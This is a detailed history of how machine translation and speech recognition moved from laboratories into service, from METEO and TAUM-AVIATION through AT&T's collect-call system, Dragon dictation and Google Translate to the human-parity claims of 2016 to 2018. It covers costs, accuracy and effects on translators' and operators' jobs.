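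Those few sentences probably mattered most to the public. *From the Real World to Real Words* (Langlais, Leplus and colleagues, 2005) reports that people were still translating Canada's weather alerts in 2005 because the software could not. It also shows that the ordinary forecasts were repetitive. More than 4 million English sentences from 2002 and 2003 used a vocabulary of only about 10,000 words, and 83% of the 122,000 test sentences appeared word for word in the rest of the collection.

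### What METEO changed for the translators

In 1982 the weather translators had a workload of 18,000 words a day. METEO received about 11,000 of them and translated about 80% of those without help, which came to about 8,800 words, or 49% of the unit's whole workload. Kittredge gives a much higher load of 30,000 words a day for about 1980. Thouin's figure is probably better, because he worked on the running system and because Macklovitch, writing from inside the Translation Bureau, also gives just over 11,000 in *Recent Canadian Experience in Machine Translation* (1984).

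Thouin put the computing cost at three or at most four Canadian cents a word, but admitted that this was partly arbitrary because the computer time would otherwise have gone unused. METEO moved to a microcomputer in October 1984, and by 1991 the government was paying half a cent a word for 45,000 words a day. John Chandioux, whose company developed and leased the system by then, gave these figures in *The MT User Experience* (Vasconcellos, Scott and colleagues, 1991). He estimated that human translators would need 30 person-years annually to do the same work. This is consistent with the volume, since 45,000 words a day is about 16 million a year, which 30 people could translate at 2,000 words a day each for 270 days.

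But the government never employed those 30 people. When METEO went national, the weather unit extended its French service across Canada without hiring anyone, and Thouin notes that it had trouble finding translators anyway. METEO is a clear case of narrow deployment with no measured replacement of translators. It did improve their job by taking over the routine sentences, and by 1982 all but one of the unit's translators had stayed at least two or three years.

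Human checking increased over the years. At first translators saw only the rejected sentences and could not correct the rest. Thouin thought it unwise for people to give up that control and wanted translators to be able to reread everything. By 1991 the law required revision. Joscelyne (1992) reports in *John Chandioux's GramR* that the goal was to turn a bulletin around in ten minutes and that human rereading took up most of that time. If revisers were reading every bulletin, METEO's automation rate in the strict sense had fallen from 80% to almost nothing, even though the machine was doing most of the translating.

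Chandioux said that revisers changed less than 4% of the output, and Boitet (1997) cites an earlier Chandioux figure of three edits per 100 words. In the Translation Bureau's own test in 1985, however, Macklovitch found that 11% of 1,257 sentences from a single day differed from the final revised version, not counting mistakes in the English original. Chandioux's figures and the Bureau's could both be right, because weather sentences average about seven words, so a few wrong words in a hundred can affect 11% of sentences.

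Even translating another country's weather bulletins required a new grammar. When the US National Weather Service needed French forecasts for the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, Chandioux's company found that it could not reuse its existing model because American forecasters wrote too differently from Canadian ones. It built a new version between February and July and revised the grammar and dictionary nine times during the Games. The system translated 306,000 words in 16 days, with three bilingual Canadian meteorologists correcting the output. The company put the system's accuracy at 93.2%.

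### TAUM-AVIATION, a good demonstration that led nowhere

In 1976, before METEO was in service, the Translation Bureau gave TAUM the harder job of translating into French the maintenance manuals for the CP-140, a coastal patrol aircraft that the military had ordered for delivery in 1980. The manuals reportedly ran to 90 million words. An estimate at the time was that four specialists would need ten years, by which point the aircraft would be obsolete, but at 2,000 words a day each they would need about 45 years. Chandioux (1977) argued that the older type of translation program was not reliable enough for texts on which lives depend.

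TAUM planned to finish a prototype in three years. It had to design new programming languages, it lost its director early on, and it grew from seven researchers to 20. To keep the problem manageable, it worked from 70,000 words of hydraulics manuals. In March 1979 the group showed its system, TAUM-AVIATION, translating the CP-140's hydraulics manuals under television lights. Macklovitch, who had worked at TAUM, calls the demonstration a success but says it was already obvious that the system could not translate the aircraft's other manuals without a lot more money, and in any case not by 1980.

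The Treasury Board, which approves federal spending, agreed to a further contract on condition that the system undergo an independent evaluation. In March 1980 the evaluator ran it on 14,000 words from hydraulics manuals for an airliner, a tank recovery vehicle and the CP-140. Three professional translators translated the same texts. Revisers then corrected all the versions and rated them for intelligibility, fidelity and style. The machine's ratings were about 80% of the translators'. However, it had produced nothing for about a third of the sentences, titles and table entries because, like METEO, it translated only what it could fully analyze. In *TAUM-AVIATION*, Isabelle and Bourbeau (1985), who helped build the system, put the failure rate at between 20% and 40%.

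The evaluator also worked out what a finished translation cost by each method.

| Cost per word, in Canadian dollars | Machine translation, then human revision | Human translation, then human revision |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the text for the computer | 0.014 | none |
| Translation | 0.079 | 0.100 |
| Revision | 0.068 | 0.030 |
| Typing and proofreading | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Total | 0.183 | 0.145 |

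The machine method took about half as much human time in translation and revision, but it cost more overall because computing was expensive. Halving the cost of the machine translation step would have closed the gap. The evaluator expected direct costs to fall once the system was in regular use.

The dictionary was a worse problem. The evaluator estimated that one person could add no more than 450 terms a year, at about $49 each. At that rate, another 10,000 terms would take 22 person-years and cost almost half a million dollars. The system would also need an operating team of eight, and it would have to translate five to six million words a year to cover the team's cost. The Bureau translated 276 million words in 1981-82, but a survey showed that maintenance manuals in hydraulics and related subjects did not regularly account for that many. In September 1981 the Bureau gave up on TAUM-AVIATION,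 having spent more than $2.7 million on machine translation between 1976 and 1980. TAUM had no other source of funds and closed.

METEO and TAUM-AVIATION came from the same laboratory, and both rejected sentences they could not analyze. METEO's 11,000 words a day came to about 4 million a year, less than TAUM-AVIATION needed to break even, so volume does not explain why only METEO succeeded. The main difference was how much their builders had to record about each word. In a maintenance manual, "Remove fitting and drain plug" could mean removing a fitting and a drain plug, or removing the fitting and then draining the plug. To rule out the second reading, someone had to record in the dictionary that tanks and reservoirs can be drained but plugs cannot. The verb "replace" needed similar treatment, because it becomes *remplacer* in French if the object is an easily replaceable part, such as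 a filter, and *remettre en place* otherwise.

This was Bar-Hillel's problem of the box in the pen, confined to a single trade. In principle TAUM could write down everything that readers of the hydraulics manuals were expected to know, but doing so was expensive, and little of the work carried over to other subjects. When TAUM tried the system on electronics manuals, the grammar did slightly better than before, but the restrictions the group had written for hydraulics words did more harm than good. The problem hardly arose in weather forecasts, where "snow" always has the same meaning.

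METEO had other advantages. A rejected weather sentence was a few words long and went to a translator who was already on duty, whereas a rejected sentence in a manual went to a highly paid specialist. METEO ran on spare computer time. Bulletins went out of date within hours, so speed mattered, and new ones arrived every day, so the developers could keep improving the system on fresh text. The CP-140's manuals were a single large job, and the project was already going to miss its deadline.

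Isabelle and Bourbeau thought the Bureau had stopped too soon. More than 70% of the system's failures had a known solution, and they estimated most of these could be fixed in 12 person-months. They may well have been right about the texts they had tested. But the evaluator worried mainly about the cost of moving the system to new subjects, and their own electronics test gave him good reason to.

A forecaster could easily leave TAUM-AVIATION out of a reference class. It had a successful public demonstration but never entered service, so a list of working systems would include METEO but not TAUM-AVIATION.

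### Readers who accepted rough translations

The Bureau also tested three commercial translation programs in 1981, on 6,300 words from trademark journals, staffing documents and the CP-140 manuals. After revision, their translations cost between 8.9 and 14.3 cents a word, less than the 14.5 cents for human translation in the earlier test. But the revisers found the output so tiresome that they often went back to the English and translated it again, and they refused to rank the programs for technical accuracy. The Bureau adopted none of them.

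One of the three, SYSTRAN, had already been in use elsewhere for a decade. Peter Toma, who had worked on Georgetown's Russian system, started developing it in 1968. In 1970 it replaced the Air Force's earlier program, which the ALPAC committee had judged harshly.

SYSTRAN was not obviously better than the Air Force's old program. *Machine Translation and Machine-Aided Translation* (Hutchins, 1978) describes an informal comparison of the old program's 1964 translation of a Russian text with SYSTRAN's 1971 translation of the same text. The share of words left untranslated rose from 1.2% to 2.3%, and a human editor changed 35% of SYSTRAN's text. Editing and page layout accounted for three-quarters of the Air Force's costs, about the same share as at the time of the ALPAC report. The Air Force kept using SYSTRAN with editors.

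The European Commission, which had to translate its documents into all the languages of its member states, took SYSTRAN's English-French version on trial. In a test for the Commission, raw SYSTRAN output scored 44% to 47% for intelligibility, and 66% after a dictionary update. Unrevised human translations scored 87% to 96%, and SYSTRAN output revised by humans scored 92% to 97%. The Commission went ahead on that basis. According to Pigott (1983), the computer cost for a 250-word page was about 125 Luxembourg francs, a very small fraction of what the Commission spent on people, mainly to correct the output. Pigott (1993) later wondered how he had kept working on a project that for years seemed to have so little chance of success.

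The best evidence that readers would accept uncorrected output comes from SYSTRAN's predecessor. In 1964 Georgetown delivered its Russian-English program to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and to Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, at Ispra in Italy. Scientists at both places read the raw translations. In a survey with 58 replies, 92% of readers rated them good or acceptable and 96% said they would recommend the service to colleagues. Reading them took 32% longer than reading human translations. Scientists who had given up on the service were probably less likely to reply, so actual satisfaction may have been lower. But Euratom kept the program until 1976, and Oak Ridge was apparently still using it in 1978, although its linguistic rules had hardly changed since 1964.

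ALPAC had judged such output nearly useless, but the committee was comparing it with human translation, which American agencies could easily buy. Hutchins inferred from the survey that many readers preferred a poor translation to none, so the service was useful to them. By their standard, machine translation without a human editor reached narrow deployment in 1964, ten years after the first demonstration and 13 years before METEO.

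NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, used machine translation both with and without human correction, as Vasconcellos and colleagues describe. In 1989 it began using a translation program experimentally to help subtitle five minutes of English news a day. Staff prepared the English text beforehand and corrected the Japanese afterwards, because NHK was responsible for what its viewers read. From 1990 it also ran the same basic program on incoming wire-service stories and left the output uncorrected, because reporters only needed to judge quickly which stories were important.

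### Banking by voice in Japan

In 1981 the Japanese telephone company NTT launched ANSER, the first mass-market speech recognition service, which let bank customers check their accounts by speaking. It succeeded in large part because more than 80% of the telephones in Japan that year had rotary dials, so most customers could not press keys to answer a computer's questions. In a typical call described by Wilpon, the computer asked for a service number, and the customer said "one, one" to get an account balance. The computer then asked for the branch number, the account number and a secret number, and read out the balance.

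ANSER recognized 16 words, the ten digits and six commands, spoken one at a time. IBM's Shoebox had shown a vocabulary of the same size and type 19 years earlier, in 1962, but ANSER accepted any caller over an ordinary telephone line. Banks had insisted that it work from any telephone.

By the early 1990s ANSER was taking 360 million calls a year for more than 600 banks and earning NTT about $30 million annually. These totals include customers who used a fax machine or a personal computer, and only about a quarter of customers chose to speak. If they called as often as everyone else, speech accounted for about 90 million of the calls. The reported recognition accuracy was 96.5%. Wilpon says that the service spared banks from hiring large numbers of people, so, like METEO, it mostly met new demand.

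Spain's telephone company had a similar reason to buy speech recognition from AT&T in 1991, since fewer than 5% of its customers had push-button telephones. The system recognized only three words, *uno*, *dos* and *tres*, and a caller could reach any of nine topics with two spoken choices.

### AT&T's collect calls

AT&T wanted speech recognition for a different purpose, to reduce the work of its existing operators. In 1985 it began studying calls that needed an operator to arrange billing, such as collect calls, which the recipient agrees to pay for. It planned to ask callers what kind of call they wanted and to recognize five phrases: the four types of call ("collect", "calling card", "person-to-person" and "third number") and "operator", for anyone who wanted a human.

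Early trials went well, except that about 20% of callers' responses contained something besides the expected phrase, from background noise to whole sentences such as "I want to make a collect call please." Recognizers of that period treated all input as words in their vocabulary. The recognizer in these trials, which had a vocabulary of five phrases, was therefore accurate only for callers who followed instructions.

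In 1989 Bell-Northern Research, a Canadian laboratory, began supplying American local telephone companies with a competing service that simplified the task by automating only the end of a collect call, when the person who answered had to say yes or no to the charges. It completed about 95% of suitable calls.

In 1990 AT&T developed wordspotting, a method for finding a key word within other speech. The recognizer compared the sound with models of its key words and with general models of other speech and noise. "I'd like to make a" and "please" matched the general models, so the recognizer could pick out "collect". AT&T also let callers speak over the recorded prompts. In field trials with wordspotting, the system completed about 95% of the calls that were candidates for speech recognition. This figure doesn't measure the share of all operator calls that the system could take over.

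AT&T announced in March 1992 that it would install the system nationally, after tests in the Dallas area in which four out of five customers rated it good or excellent. Installation would begin in Jacksonville and Seattle that summer and finish by early 1994. When the computer could not understand a caller, or the caller said "operator", a person came on the line. Wilpon projected that the system would be handling more than a billion calls a year by the end of 1993. Installation came seven years after the first study and 40 years after the Bell Labs digit machine.

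Lauren Weinstein, a telecommunications consultant, worried that a system listening for "no" might hang up when someone answering a collect call said "I don't know". In the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators*, he said that trials were limited and that people would be confused once the system was in general use.

### Did AT&T need fewer operators?

AT&T expected the system to replace 3,000 to 6,000 of its 18,000 operators (17% to 33%) by the end of 1994, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology*. The Los Angeles Times reported that AT&T would close 21 of its 31 operator offices, while Tech Monitor reported that it would close 31 offices in 21 states and also cut 200 to 400 management jobs. AT&T said it hoped to offer other positions to everyone affected and would give up to 104 weeks' severance pay to those it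 could not place. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), the operators' main union, made the issue a priority in its contract talks.

The forecast is consistent with Wilpon's estimate of call volume. If an operator spends 1,700 hours a year handling calls, 3,000 to 6,000 operators supply 18 billion to 37 billion seconds of work, or 18 to 37 seconds for each of a billion calls. That is a believable amount of time for an operator to spend on a collect call. But both numbers were AT&T projections, so they may rest on the same planning assumptions.

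It is harder to establish whether 3,000 or more operator jobs actually disappeared. Wilpon's chapter came out in 1994, the year the forecast fell due, and it gives figures for calls and dollars but not for any change in the number of operators. AT&T's figure is therefore best treated as a plan. Some years later, *Operators Still a Human Voice in Changing Telecom World*, a report from the union CWA, described operator employment as dwindling, which supports the direction of the forecast, but it also showed that AT&T still had operators.

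Even an exact count would not isolate the effect of speech recognition, because telephone companies had been reducing operators' work by other means for decades. The patent application *Automation of Telephone Operator Assistance Calls* lists some of them. Customers began dialing their own long-distance calls, then began dialing even the calls that still needed an operator, and machines began recording the charges. AT&T was also shrinking for reasons that had little to do with collect calls. Between the 1984 breakup of its telephone monopoly and the mid-1990s, it eliminated nearly 150,000 union-represented jobs, about 60% of the total.

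A smaller service in New England allows a better estimate of how much work speech recognition removed. When someone dialed a number that was out of service, some older telephone exchanges could not pass on which number it was, so an operator had to ask. From early 1990 a computer asked instead, and callers could either say the digits or press them on a push-button telephone. *The VOIS project in retrospect* (Ortel and Yashchin, 1993) reports that calls to these operators fell by 85%, but that callers used speech in only 45% of the calls that the computer completed. Speech recognition therefore handled about 38 of every 100 calls that operators would once have taken, and push buttons handled about 47.

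The service began with 20,000 calls a day but handled only about 9 million in three years, or roughly 8,000 a day, probably because the telephone company was replacing the old exchanges. By 1993 the company had almost finished, and callers no longer needed to be asked the question that the computer had taken over from the operators.

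## Dictation software and free web translation, 1980 to 2015

TAUM-AVIATION failed largely because people had to write down the information the program used about each word. From the 1970s, a few researchers tried having computers estimate the information they used from recordings and texts. They started with speech, and by 1990 a group at IBM was applying the same idea to translation. This approach led to dictation software that anyone could buy and free translation on the web.

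### Recognizing speech with probabilities

Jim and Janet Baker, a mathematician and a biophysicist, moved to Carnegie-Mellon in 1972 to work on speech, while ARPA's program was running there. Garfinkel's 1998 magazine profile, *Enter the Dragon*, describes how their approach differed sharply from the prevailing view. Many AI researchers thought, as Pierce did, that a machine had to understand a sentence before it could transcribe it. The Bakers' program used only probabilities, with no rules of grammar or facts about the world, and critics told them that this was mathematics, not language.

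Their main tool was the hidden Markov model, which treats a word as a chain of sounds. The program cuts a recording into short slices. From one slice to the next, the model either stays on the same sound or moves to the next one, and each sound has its own probability of producing each kind of slice. The chain is "hidden" because the program has to infer the sounds from the slices.

A model of the word "no" might have two sounds, *n* and *o*. In this example, *n* produces a humming slice 80% of the time and an open one 20%, while *o* produces a humming slice 10% of the time and an open one 90%. After each slice, the model is equally likely to stay on the same sound or move on. The recording has three slices: hum, hum, open. If the speaker said "no", the first slice came from *n* and the last from *o*, but the middle one could have come from either.

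| Sounds behind the three slices | Probability |
|---|---|
| n, n, o | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.144 |
| n, o, o | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.018 |

The total for "no" is 0.162. A model of "oh", which has only the sound *o*, gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.00225, so "no" fits the recording about 72 times better. A model can stay on a sound for any number of slices, so it works for both slow and fast speakers. The probabilities come from transcribed recordings, so nobody has to write them by hand.

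The program then multiplies the probability of the sound by the probability that anyone would say those words, which it estimates by counting how often words follow one another in English. Dragon Systems, the company the Bakers later founded, illustrated this to Garfinkel with "I love you". The words "I'll of view" match the sound well but almost never occur in that order. "I loathe you" is normal English, but "loathe" matches the sound less well. "I love Hugh" matches the sound well and is normal English, and the program might choose it if the speaker had already mentioned Hugh.

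Unlike Harpy's grammar, a statistical model gives an odd sentence a low probability instead of ruling it out, so speakers could say anything that used only words in the vocabulary.

### Learning to translate from parallel texts

Warren Weaver had suggested a statistical attack on translation in 1949. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, gave preliminary results for French to English 41 years later. Their group at IBM looked for the English sentence E that best accounts for a French sentence F:

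best E = the E with the highest P(E) × P(F given E)

The first factor, as in speech recognition, is the probability that someone would write E. The second is the probability that F is the French translation of E. The program estimates this from parallel texts, which exist in both languages, such as the published debates of Canada's parliament.

Suppose the parallel text has two pairs, "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower". At first the program treats each French word in a pair as equally likely to match either English word in that pair.

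1. It counts. "La" appears with "the" in both pairs, while "maison" and "fleur" appear with it once each. The probability that "the" becomes "la" is therefore 50%, and it is 25% for each of the others. "House" has appeared once each with "la" and "maison", so those are 50% each.
2. It counts again with these figures. "The" is now a weaker explanation for "maison" than "house" is (25% against 50%), so the program credits two-thirds of "maison" to "house". The probability that "house" becomes "maison" rises to 57%.
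3. It repeats the count until "house" goes with "maison" almost every time.

With this method, adding a new term takes only more parallel text and computing, and work on one subject or language carries over to the next.

### Dictation goes on sale

The Bakers joined IBM in 1975 and built a program that recognized continuous speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary. A mainframe needed about an hour to decode one sentence. The Bakers wanted to try simpler versions on real users, but IBM's managers thought this was premature, and the couple left in 1979. IBM's speech group later built an experimental dictation machine called Tangora, which by the mid-1980s could recognize about 20,000 words if the speaker paused after each one.

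The Bakers founded Dragon in 1982. In 1986, Xerox workers wearing microphones and radio transmitters used Dragon's technology to audit Xerox's inventory of 2.2 million parts. In 1990, Dragon released DragonDictate-30K, the first general dictation program with a large vocabulary. Baker (1989), in *Dragondictate (TM)-30k*, says that first-time users did not have to train it. The program came with models of 16,000 common words and phrases, which grew to 30,000 with use, and an 80,000-word backup dictionary. Popular histories give its price as $9,000.

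Disabled people, including the actor Christopher Reeve, soon began using DragonDictate because it let them run a computer entirely by voice. Many others could enter text faster with it than by typing, but they disliked pausing after every word, and the general public did not buy it.

In late 1993 the Bakers worked out from the growth in computer speed and memory that good desktop machines would be able to handle continuous dictation within a few years. Most of the industry thought it was at least five years away. Dragon NaturallySpeaking went on sale in June 1997 with a vocabulary of 230,000 words, and IBM's ViaVoice followed in August. Users first had to read aloud to the program for 45 minutes to an hour.

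Dragon cut its price from $700 to $199 within months because IBM was charging $99. By the end of 1997 the two companies had sold 75,645 copies between them. Garfinkel dictated the first draft of his article with NaturallySpeaking. In *Tell it like it really is*, a review of the same generation of products in the British education weekly *TES*, the reviewer admits at the end that he did not dictate it.

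### Why people kept typing

Dragon estimated that the average computer user typed fewer than 30 words a minute. Garfinkel reported that most people could dictate more than 100 words a minute with 95% to 99% accuracy. At 30 and 100 words a minute, a word takes 2 seconds to type and 0.6 seconds to say, so dictation saves 1.4 seconds a word. At 95% accuracy there is one error in every 20 words, so dictation is faster only if the user can find and fix each error in less than the 28 seconds saved on those 20 words.

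| Typing speed | Longest correction time at which dictation still wins, 99% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words a minute | 140 seconds | 28 seconds | 5.6 seconds |
| 60 words a minute | 40 seconds | 8 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

The last column is included because *Speech Recognition Software Finally Works* (Live Science, 2007) put the 1997 program's accuracy at about 75%. Garfinkel's higher range may describe practiced users or may have come from the vendors. Either way, a fast typist had little to gain from the program.

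Finding errors was slow because a recognizer prints real words, so a spelling checker doesn't flag "Austin" when the user said "Boston". NaturallySpeaking users fixed an error by saying "correct" and repeating or spelling the word, while ViaVoice users had to go back to the keyboard. Carl Sassenrath, a software developer who had hurt his hand, tried Microsoft's recognizer in 2005 and complained that it was "still a joke" because his article had taken ten times as long as usual. This is one annoyed user's estimate, but it shows that corrections can cancel the time saved by speaking.

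Dictation was also a poor fit for offices. Garfinkel found that if someone knocked on the door and he answered without switching the program off, his reply appeared in the document. He found that composing aloud took more concentration than typing.

Doctors and lawyers had more reason to put up with errors. In 2005 Alex Acero, a research manager at Microsoft, told IT World Canada that dictation was widely used in medicine and law. The programs included the vocabulary of those fields, and about 90% accuracy was good enough because the alternative was to have someone type up a tape. A later section covers what happened to the typists.

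All these figures are for people speaking carefully to a machine. In US government tests around 1997, the best systems got about 7% of the words wrong when people read newspaper articles aloud, and a third or more wrong on telephone conversations. At those error rates, an executive could dictate a letter but could not get a usable transcript of a meeting. In his 1997 paper *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications*, Rabiner judged recognizers accurate enough for dictation if the interface was good, but called the error rates on radio broadcasts and telephone conversations prohibitive.

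### Bill Gates's forecasts

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicted for two decades that people would soon talk to their computers, and seven of his forecasts have dates, so they can be scored. The first ran in the magazine OMNI in 1987 and is reprinted in Smithsonian Magazine's *1987 Predictions From Bill Gates* (2012). Elon University's database of predictions includes a passage from his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*. *Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition* (Schreiber, 2006) quotes a 1997 statement, and the blogger rahulsince1983 (2005) reposted a news report of another forecast that looked ahead to 2014. IT World Canada reported a forecast he made in Singapore, and *Bill Gates in Singapore* (Bourne, 2005) described the talk a week later. The other two are in transcripts of his speeches, *Remarks by Bill Gates* (Gates, 2001) and *College Tour* (Gates, 2008).

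| Made | Forecast | Due | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1987 | "Serious voice recognition" that calls up any picture, music or video at home | 2007 | Missed by at least four years | Smithsonian Magazine |
| 1995 | Computers can decipher an arbitrary spoken sentence | 2005 | Right for careful dictation, wrong for conversation | Elon University |
| October 1997 | Perfected speech recognition is a standard part of the interface | 2007 | Half right: Windows included it, but it was far from perfect | Schreiber |
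| April 2001 | Speech moves into the mainstream | 2006 to 2011 | Missed on PCs; close on phones by 2011 | Gates |
| About 2004 | Speech is mainstream in every device | 2014 | Right for smartphones, wrong for "every device" | rahulsince1983 |
| June 2005 | Voice commands to PCs are mainstream | 2008 to 2009 | Missed | IT World Canada |
| February 2008 | More searches by speech than by keyboard | 2013 | Missed by a wide margin | Gates |

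The last forecast is the easiest to check. Google introduced voice search in 2009 and Apple introduced Siri in 2011, but Fortune (2016) described such software as only then becoming good enough to feel useful. That year, Google said speech accounted for about a fifth of searches in its mobile app and on Android phones.

*See BillG follow the DRY Principle* (Tilkov, 2005) reproduces a list of target years for speech recognition, from 2001 to 2015. The blogger Matthew Thomas compiled it from statements made since 1997 by Bill Gates, who had speech software to sell. Three of the seven forecasts were wrong and the other four were partly right. This count leaves out forecasts without a clear deadline, such as a remark that speech would go mainstream "somewhere over the next decade", which probably makes Gates's record look slightly better than it was.

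Gates's main mistake was about users. In a 2007 interview reprinted in Microsoft's *Bill Gates talks about Speech Recognition*, the interviewer pointed out that speech was catching on slowly. Gates replied that millions of people loved dictation, mostly because they had injuries or busy hands. He conceded that for everyone else the keyboard "has worked so well" that phones were getting keyboards too. He expected voice search on phones to change this, and ordinary people did take up speech on phones. Acero had forecast more accurately in 2005 that dictation at a desk would probably be among the last uses to become common.

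Forecasts about the software tended to be too cautious. In the fall of 1995 commentators were saying that continuous dictation on a PC would not come before 2000, but it came in 1997. *Voice Recognition Improves, but Keep Your Mouse Handy* (Los Angeles Times, 1998) includes its reviewer's admission that he was wrong to tell a radio audience around 1990 that accurate, fast recognition would not arrive that century. Dragon's managers had been right about the software but were too optimistic about its users, predicting in 1998 that within five years a computer without speech recognition would seem as primitive as one without a mouse.

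### Free translation on the web

The first widely used free translation service was Babel Fish, which the search engine AltaVista launched in December 1997 using SYSTRAN's rule-based software. In 2001, Google began offering a similar service, which used commercial software to translate eight languages to and from English. Franz Och, who later led Google's translation research, writes in the company's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012) that the quality wasn't very good and hardly improved in the first few years.

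Google started work on a statistical system in 2003 and recruited Och, who had done well with such systems in government-sponsored contests. His team collected human translations from the web, and Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) reports that the books Google was scanning for its search service contained many more. The system got strong results in the US government's annual translation evaluation, but it needed 40 hours on 1,000 machines to translate 1,000 sentences, or 40 machine-hours per sentence. A year later it could translate a sentence in under a second.

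Google released statistical translation for Chinese and then Arabic in early 2006. Och (2006) announced the new method on 28 April in *Statistical machine translation live*. He warned that it worked better on news than on novels and advised against trying it on poetry.

Free web translation was much more useful to readers than to publishers. Readers could use it to get the gist of a text they otherwise couldn't read, while publishers needed a translation they could put out under their own name. Euratom and NHK's newsroom had used raw machine translation for gist long before the web, while the European Commission paid people to correct SYSTRAN's output.

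By 2012 Google Translate had more than 200 million monthly users and supported 64 languages, and over 92% of its traffic came from outside the United States. Och wrote that it translated roughly enough text each day to fill a million books, about as much as the world's professional translators produced in a year. The two comparisons are roughly consistent. A million books of 80,000 words contain 80 billion words, a year's work for 160,000 people who each translate 2,000 words a day for 250 days.

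If Och's estimate is right, the same work would have taken about 365 times as many professional translators, so nearly all of it was text that nobody would have paid to translate, such as foreign news stories, messages and shop pages that one person wanted to read once. Even if every word that professionals translated in 2012 had also gone through Google, it would have made up less than 0.3% of the total. This is weak evidence about the professionals' own work, because a free service could take a large share of their paid texts without its total changing noticeably. A later section covers their jobs. Och wrote that for "nuanced or mission-critical translations, nothing beats a human translator".

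### The lags for each technology

| Technology and step | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation with pauses, laboratory to product | IBM's Tangora, mid-1980s | DragonDictate, 1990 | About 5 years |
| Continuous dictation, laboratory to product | IBM's 1,000-word program, 1975 to 1979 | NaturallySpeaking, 1997 | 18 to 22 years |
| Dictation by doctors and lawyers, product to routine use | DragonDictate, 1990 | Wide use, by 2005 | At most 15 years |
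| Dictation by office workers, product to routine use | NaturallySpeaking, 1997 | Not by 2015 | More than 18 years |
| Voice search on phones, product to routine use | Google, 2009 | About 2016 | About 7 years |
| Statistical translation, laboratory to product | IBM's first results, 1990 | Google, 2006 | 16 years |
| Translation for gist, product to routine use | Google, 2006 | 200 million monthly users, by 2012 | At most 6 years |
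| Translation for publication without a human check, product to routine use | Google, 2006 | Not by 2012 | More than 6 years |

A different starting point would change some of these lags a great deal. Language Weaver was trying to sell statistical translation before Google, and *The Language Weaver Arabic to English Statistical Machine Translation Software System* (Fraser and Wong, 2007) dates the start of the company's commercial Arabic system to spring 2003, 13 years after IBM's paper. If the clock for gist translation starts with Babel Fish in 1997, the lag grows from six years to as many as 15. If the laboratory date is that of Google's own test result, which Och described in August 2005 in *The machines do the translating*, the lag from laboratory to product is eight months.

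## Claims of human parity and the harder tests that followed, 2016 to 2026

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recognizer made no more mistakes on telephone conversations than professional transcribers did. In March 2018 it made a similar announcement about translating Chinese news into English. Both were claims of human parity, meaning that a system scores as well as people on a given test set. Other researchers soon ran harder versions of both tests, and people usually did better than the machines. By 2025 machines were also beating people on many of the harder translation tests.

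### Neural networks and a two-year lag

Both of Microsoft's systems used neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the network's output matches a large set of examples. The statistical translators of the 2000s joined separately built parts, most of which relied on counts, whereas a neural translator learns a single function from the whole source sentence to the whole translation. It also represents each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts, so what it learns about "frigate" helps it translate "destroyer". A table of counts treats the two words as unrelated. In speech recognition, neural networks first replaced the component that judged which sound each slice of a recording contained, and they could use much more of the surrounding recording.

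In September 2014, researchers at Google and a group around Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal separately published neural translation systems that worked about as well as statistical ones. Google's system scored 0.348 on BLEU in an English-French test, against 0.333 for a statistical system. On 27 September 2016, Google began using a neural system for all Chinese-to-English requests on its free service, about 18 million a day. By mid-November it had switched eight languages.

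Neural translation went from its first strong published results to general deployment in two years, the shortest such lag in this history. Statistical translation had taken 16 years. But researchers in Spain had published neural translators with tiny vocabularies in 1997, and counting from then, the lag was 19 years.

Google could move quickly because it already had a service with hundreds of millions of users, who did not have to learn anything new. Its engineers mainly had to reduce the computing needed to run the network, partly by storing its numbers less precisely. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports roughly 60% fewer errors than the old system on several popular language pairs, based on people's side-by-side comparisons of isolated, simple sentences. It also describes the system as approaching the accuracy of "average bilingual human translators" on some test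 sets, which is a lower standard than professional translation.

### How many mistakes people make on the telephone test

Microsoft's speech claim depended on two sets of recorded calls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used in an evaluation in 2000. The Switchboard set has strangers discussing an assigned topic, while the CallHome set has friends and relatives talking about whatever they like. Each set has about 21,500 words from 40 speakers.

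Researchers had long quoted 4% as the human error rate on such calls, but Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced the figure to an unexplained "personal communication" and measured the rate themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings every week to a commercial transcription company, where one person typed a transcript and a second corrected it. One week Microsoft added the test recordings to the batch without comment, so the transcribers treated them as ordinary work.

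IBM, which had a competing recognizer, thought the resulting human error rate looked high and ran its own measurement. According to *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), IBM's supplier picked four people with good records and taught them the conventions of the official transcripts. Three of them independently transcribed everything, listening three or four times, and the fourth checked their work. This took about 14 to 16 hours of labor per hour of recording.

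| Transcript | Switchboard word error rate | CallHome word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcription company, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's recognizer, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's recognizer, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's system made about 21 fewer word errors than the human transcribers on Switchboard. IBM concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but a "distant dream" on CallHome. IBM's estimate of human accuracy is slightly generous because it uses the best of three results. The three checked transcripts had an average error rate of 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome, and machines were still well behind that average on CallHome's family calls.

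Microsoft measured the human accuracy a customer would get from an ordinary supplier, so its figure is the better comparison for someone deciding whether to buy a machine transcript instead. IBM measured how accurately people can transcribe when they take great care.

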